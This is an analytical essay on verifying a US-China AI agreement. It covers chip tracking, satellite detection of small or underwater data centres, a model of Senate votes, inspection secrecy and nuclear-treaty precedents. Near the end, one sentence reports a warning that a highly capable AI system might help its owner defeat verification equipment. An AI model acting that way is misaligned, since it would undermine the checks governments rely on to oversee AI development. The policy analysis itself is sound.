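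*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. The three technical ones are security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary spying. The next table combines these findings with those of Harack and colleagues and of *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

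| What a government would want to know | How it could check | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Where new AI chips go | Track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre | Technically feasible now, because very few companies can make them |
| What a declared data centre is computing | Built-in chip features, attached devices, re-running samples of the work | Attached devices might take months to build and install; new chip features would take years |
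| Whether staff know of a violation | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Available soon, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| Whether undeclared data centres exist | Satellites, electricity records, chip sales | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Whether researchers have found better algorithms | Controls on the researchers themselves | Probably not workable |

IFP, a Washington think tank, believes that none of the technical tools for AI verification are mature. It says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

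### A hundred chips in a container

Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers are unusual for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten found that smaller sites lack this clue. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

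Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. If a government were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) looks at one possible hiding place, the seabed. Nobody had seriously studied how easy it would be to detect a data centre there.

Small sites matter because some proposed limits are low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the 100 chips in the container would pass the limit in a little under ten months, and 1,000 chips in a month.

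*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings. This should work well for new chips, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

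### Seventy-two votes or sixty-two

In the acceptance model used earlier, better monitoring reduces only the expected loss from undetected cheating, so it can win over conditional opponents but not unconditional ones.

The number of senators who oppose an AI treaty isn't enough to predict whether better verification would get it approved, because that also depends on how many of them are conditional opponents. Suppose that 50 senators support the treaty, 22 are conditional opponents and 28 are unconditional opponents. If the verification satisfies all 22, the treaty gets 72 votes, five more than the 67 it needs. If only 12 of the 50 opponents were conditional, the same verification would yield 62 votes and the treaty would fail.

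Conditional opponents also differ in how much verification they want. Suppose all 22 in the first Senate put the benefit of the other side's restraint at 10, the loss from undetected cheating at 40 and the chance of cheating at one half. Ten of them put the loss from American restraint at 4, six at 7 and six at 9, so they need detection above 70, 85 and 95 per cent respectively. Monitoring that catches 80 per cent of cheating produces 60 votes. Raising it to 90 per cent produces 66, one short of the 67 needed. A further rise to 96 per cent, which engineers might regard as a refinement, would decide the vote in this Senate but could never do so in the second.

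### Losing an excuse, gaining cover

Good verification might also win votes indirectly. If opponents could no longer say that China would cheat undetected, some might find their refusal harder to defend. The two nuclear treaties give this idea little support. Barry Goldwater conceded that SALT II was verifiable and opposed it anyway, and better test monitoring after 1999 did not lead to a second vote on the test ban. Opponents of AI restraint also have other respectable arguments, such as delayed medical research. Losing the cheating argument would probably hurt them most with undecided colleagues, who might otherwise have accepted that argument without studying the technology.

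Those undecided legislators might also want an answer to the charge that they are helping China win, and being able to point to inspectors in Chinese data centres would give them a good one. Baker and colleagues think this charge has already had an effect. Lobbyists used it in Congress against AI regulation, and senior legislators from both parties later opposed prominent safety proposals.

It is less clear that voters would care about better verification. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slow. People who already want a slowdown may not need to hear about chip tracking. Public support for SALT II fell while several senators were becoming more confident about monitoring. In 2010, a few moderate Republicans had political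 cover to vote for New START because the vote came just after an election.

### When the other side's promise becomes believable

The simple model counts the full benefit of an agreement even if the other side cheats. A more realistic version counts the benefit only if the other side complies:

$$(1-q)B - C - (1-d)\,qL > 0$$

Here q is again the chance of cheating and d the chance of detecting it in time. Suppose a senator puts B at 10, C at 7 and L at 40, and monitoring catches 90 per cent of cheating in time (d = 0.9). If the chance of cheating stays at 50 per cent (q = 0.5), the agreement is worth 5 − 7 − 2 = −4 to him. If fear of getting caught cuts that chance to 10 per cent (q = 0.1), the agreement is worth 9 − 7 − 0.4 = 1.6, and he votes yes.

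This could be the most valuable indirect effect for AI. Baker and colleagues point out that one country's caution may do little good if another country's carelessness can cause the same global damage. Almost all of a promise's value then depends on whether other countries believe it. Beijing also has more reason to keep its side of an agreement if it can see that American companies are keeping theirs.

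None of this would move a senator with C at 11. Deterrence also depends on what happens after a violation is discovered, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze. A senator who doubts that Washington would respond has little reason to expect Beijing to fear getting caught.

### Narrower limits

Better tools could also change what an agreement has to forbid. According to IFP, governments that wanted a reliable deal today would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. With tools that could distinguish dangerous training from ordinary use, they could restrict only the dangerous training. IFP warns that without such tools, "pacing" AI development could become "a euphemism for pausing it". Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect more political support for methods that let permitted work continue.

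In the model, a narrower limit lowers C. Someone who puts C at 11 for a general shutdown might put it at 5 for a limit on a few kinds of training run. He would be an unconditional opponent of the shutdown but only a conditional opponent of the narrower agreement. This might be true of critics who mainly fear losing medical and economic benefits.

A narrower agreement may also prevent less harm, which lowers B. Supporters who fear any path to superintelligence might then think it too weak.

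### What inspectors might learn

Inspection can itself do harm if it exposes secrets. An AI company's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. For military data centres, a list of chip locations could also serve as a list of targets.

Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and give examples involving other kinds of weapons. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign governments would use what they learned to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to look into the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

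They propose a way to check AI work without revealing it:

1. As a data centre runs, its equipment produces a short code for each piece of data, program and model. The code reveals nothing about the contents but would not match if anyone changed them later.
2. The two governments build and guard a neutral data centre together.
3. The company sends the real files there in encrypted form, and the computers confirm that they match the codes.
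4. The computers test whether the work broke the rules, and only the answer leaves the building.

One suggestion for military sites is to study data centres in containers, which inspectors could check and monitor while the owner kept their locations secret. If these methods worked, they could provide good detection without much added cost. But nobody has built such a system on the necessary scale. An agreement made soon would depend more on human inspectors, and the FBI and CIA strongly objected to Soviet inspectors in 1987.

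If six of the 72 senators who backed the treaty turned against it because of foreign inspectors, it would have 66 votes, one short of the 67 it needs. Some of the six might be among the original 50 supporters, since a senator from a state with many data centres could favour restraint in principle and still not want Chinese officials inside them.

Baker and colleagues add that verification could give whoever runs it too much information and power. They suggest limiting verification to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These safeguards might reassure people who fear official control over companies, but exempting smaller projects would leave more work that inspectors could not see.

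### Demands that grow with the technology

AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. An agreement that limits computation must therefore lower its limit over time to keep covering the same danger. Suppose the computation needed for a dangerous model falls by two-thirds every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four. Satellites that could easily find the 100,000-chip project would have little chance of finding the 1,000-chip one.

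A senator could therefore support an AI agreement one year and sincerely demand much better verification a few years later. Supporters would see this as moving the goalposts, as Pierce Corden accused opponents of the test ban of doing. In the test ban debate, however, the explosions that mattered for developing advanced weapons stayed roughly the same size while the instruments improved. With AI, the instruments would have to improve just to keep verification as effective as before. If models also became more dangerous, L would rise, giving the senator a second good reason to ask for better verification.

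Opponents could cite the same facts insincerely. Anyone who wanted to block an agreement could always ask about next year's algorithms, and no inspector could answer with certainty.

### If the president decides

If a president made the deal as an executive agreement, the two-thirds rule would not apply, and the 38 unconditional opponents in the second invented Senate could not block it on their own. If Congress had to pass a law to carry out the deal, the House would also have to agree, but 62 votes would be enough in the Senate, even to end a filibuster, which usually takes 60. The most important question would then be whether the president was a conditional opponent.

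Harack and colleagues argue that better verification can make governments willing to negotiate, and give the INF Treaty as an example. New inspection methods did give governments more options, but Moscow also had to decide to let inspectors in, and no technology could have forced it to. Their other examples suggest that how much verification governments demand depends on the stakes. Governments did not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the verification problem, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a solution, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

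President Trump has also accepted commitments without verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue he and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026 has no means of verification or enforcement. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues expect AI-enabled weapons to remain one of the hardest areas to verify, even after five more years of work.

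Trump agreed with Xi that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. The lack of verification evidently did not stop him, probably because he had to give up so little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Senate similarly approved the Moscow Treaty, which required little of the United States and had no verification provisions of its own. Neither case shows what a president would want before letting inspectors stop an American company from training its next model.

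Better verification might not be enough for such a deal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes his view that China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. A Chinese leader who believes that has a reason to refuse even a perfectly verified freeze, because it would keep China in second place.

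An executive agreement would also be easier for the next president to abandon. Beijing would have to consider whether the restraint would outlast one administration, and it could not learn that from chip tracking.

### What the researchers say about political will

Researchers who design these tools do not claim that technology will settle the politics. Harack and colleagues write that without political will to install verification equipment, AI computation "will remain largely unverifiable". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more confident about the technology. It judges that its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think verification could make more cooperation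 possible between the two countries, but say that practical arrangements still need testing and discussions with officials and companies.

Better verification might persuade some politicians to support restraint, but politicians have to fund much of the work first. A politician who opposes restraint unconditionally could refuse to fund it and then truthfully say that verification was not ready. The Reagan administration did something similar in 1987 over seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

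Opponents of AI restraint might support building verification tools for other reasons. IFP wants the government to fund them as preparation, without deciding now to slow AI down, and recommends them alongside tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. Baker and colleagues note that if Washington could check how foreign customers used American chips, it might be able to replace some export bans with narrower rules, and companies could sell more. A senator who rejects any pause could support the research for either reason, so his vote for it would be weak evidence of how he would vote on a treaty.

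In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Their letter shows that people inside the industry want the option of pacing development, though they may not all agree to use it.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Advocates of AI verification often point to nuclear arms control. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, credits verification technology with "extraordinary international coordination" on nuclear development. The comparison is useful for the basic problem of distrust between two rivals, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect whose support verification could win.

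Governments owned the missiles that SALT II would have limited, but private companies build most advanced AI. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that even a channel for reporting incidents would first require both governments to make their own companies report them. The draft superintelligence agreement argues that officials already monitor private businesses continuously. American slaughterhouses, for example, cannot operate without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors work for the American government, not a rival. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, and its burden on American companies was one of the main complaints against it in the Senate.

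AI also changes faster than missiles did. A limit on launchers would have meant the same thing in 1985 as in 1979, but a limit on computation might be out of date within a couple of years. Scher and Thiergart warn that a highly capable AI system might help its owner defeat the verification equipment, which no missile could do.

Even perfect equipment could show only that a company had followed the rule. Baker and colleagues stress that somebody would still have to show that the rule reduced the danger. Nobody had to prove that a nuclear warhead could destroy a city, but politicians and researchers still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A senator who thinks the danger is exaggerated sees little value in the other side's restraint, and verification gives him no reason to value it more.

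Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or a clear experimental result could create a consensus about the danger, which is now disputed, as the Cuban missile crisis helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate. Some unconditional opponents of restraint would then accept it if verification worked. If governments had waited for such an event before developing verification, they might not have a working system for several years.
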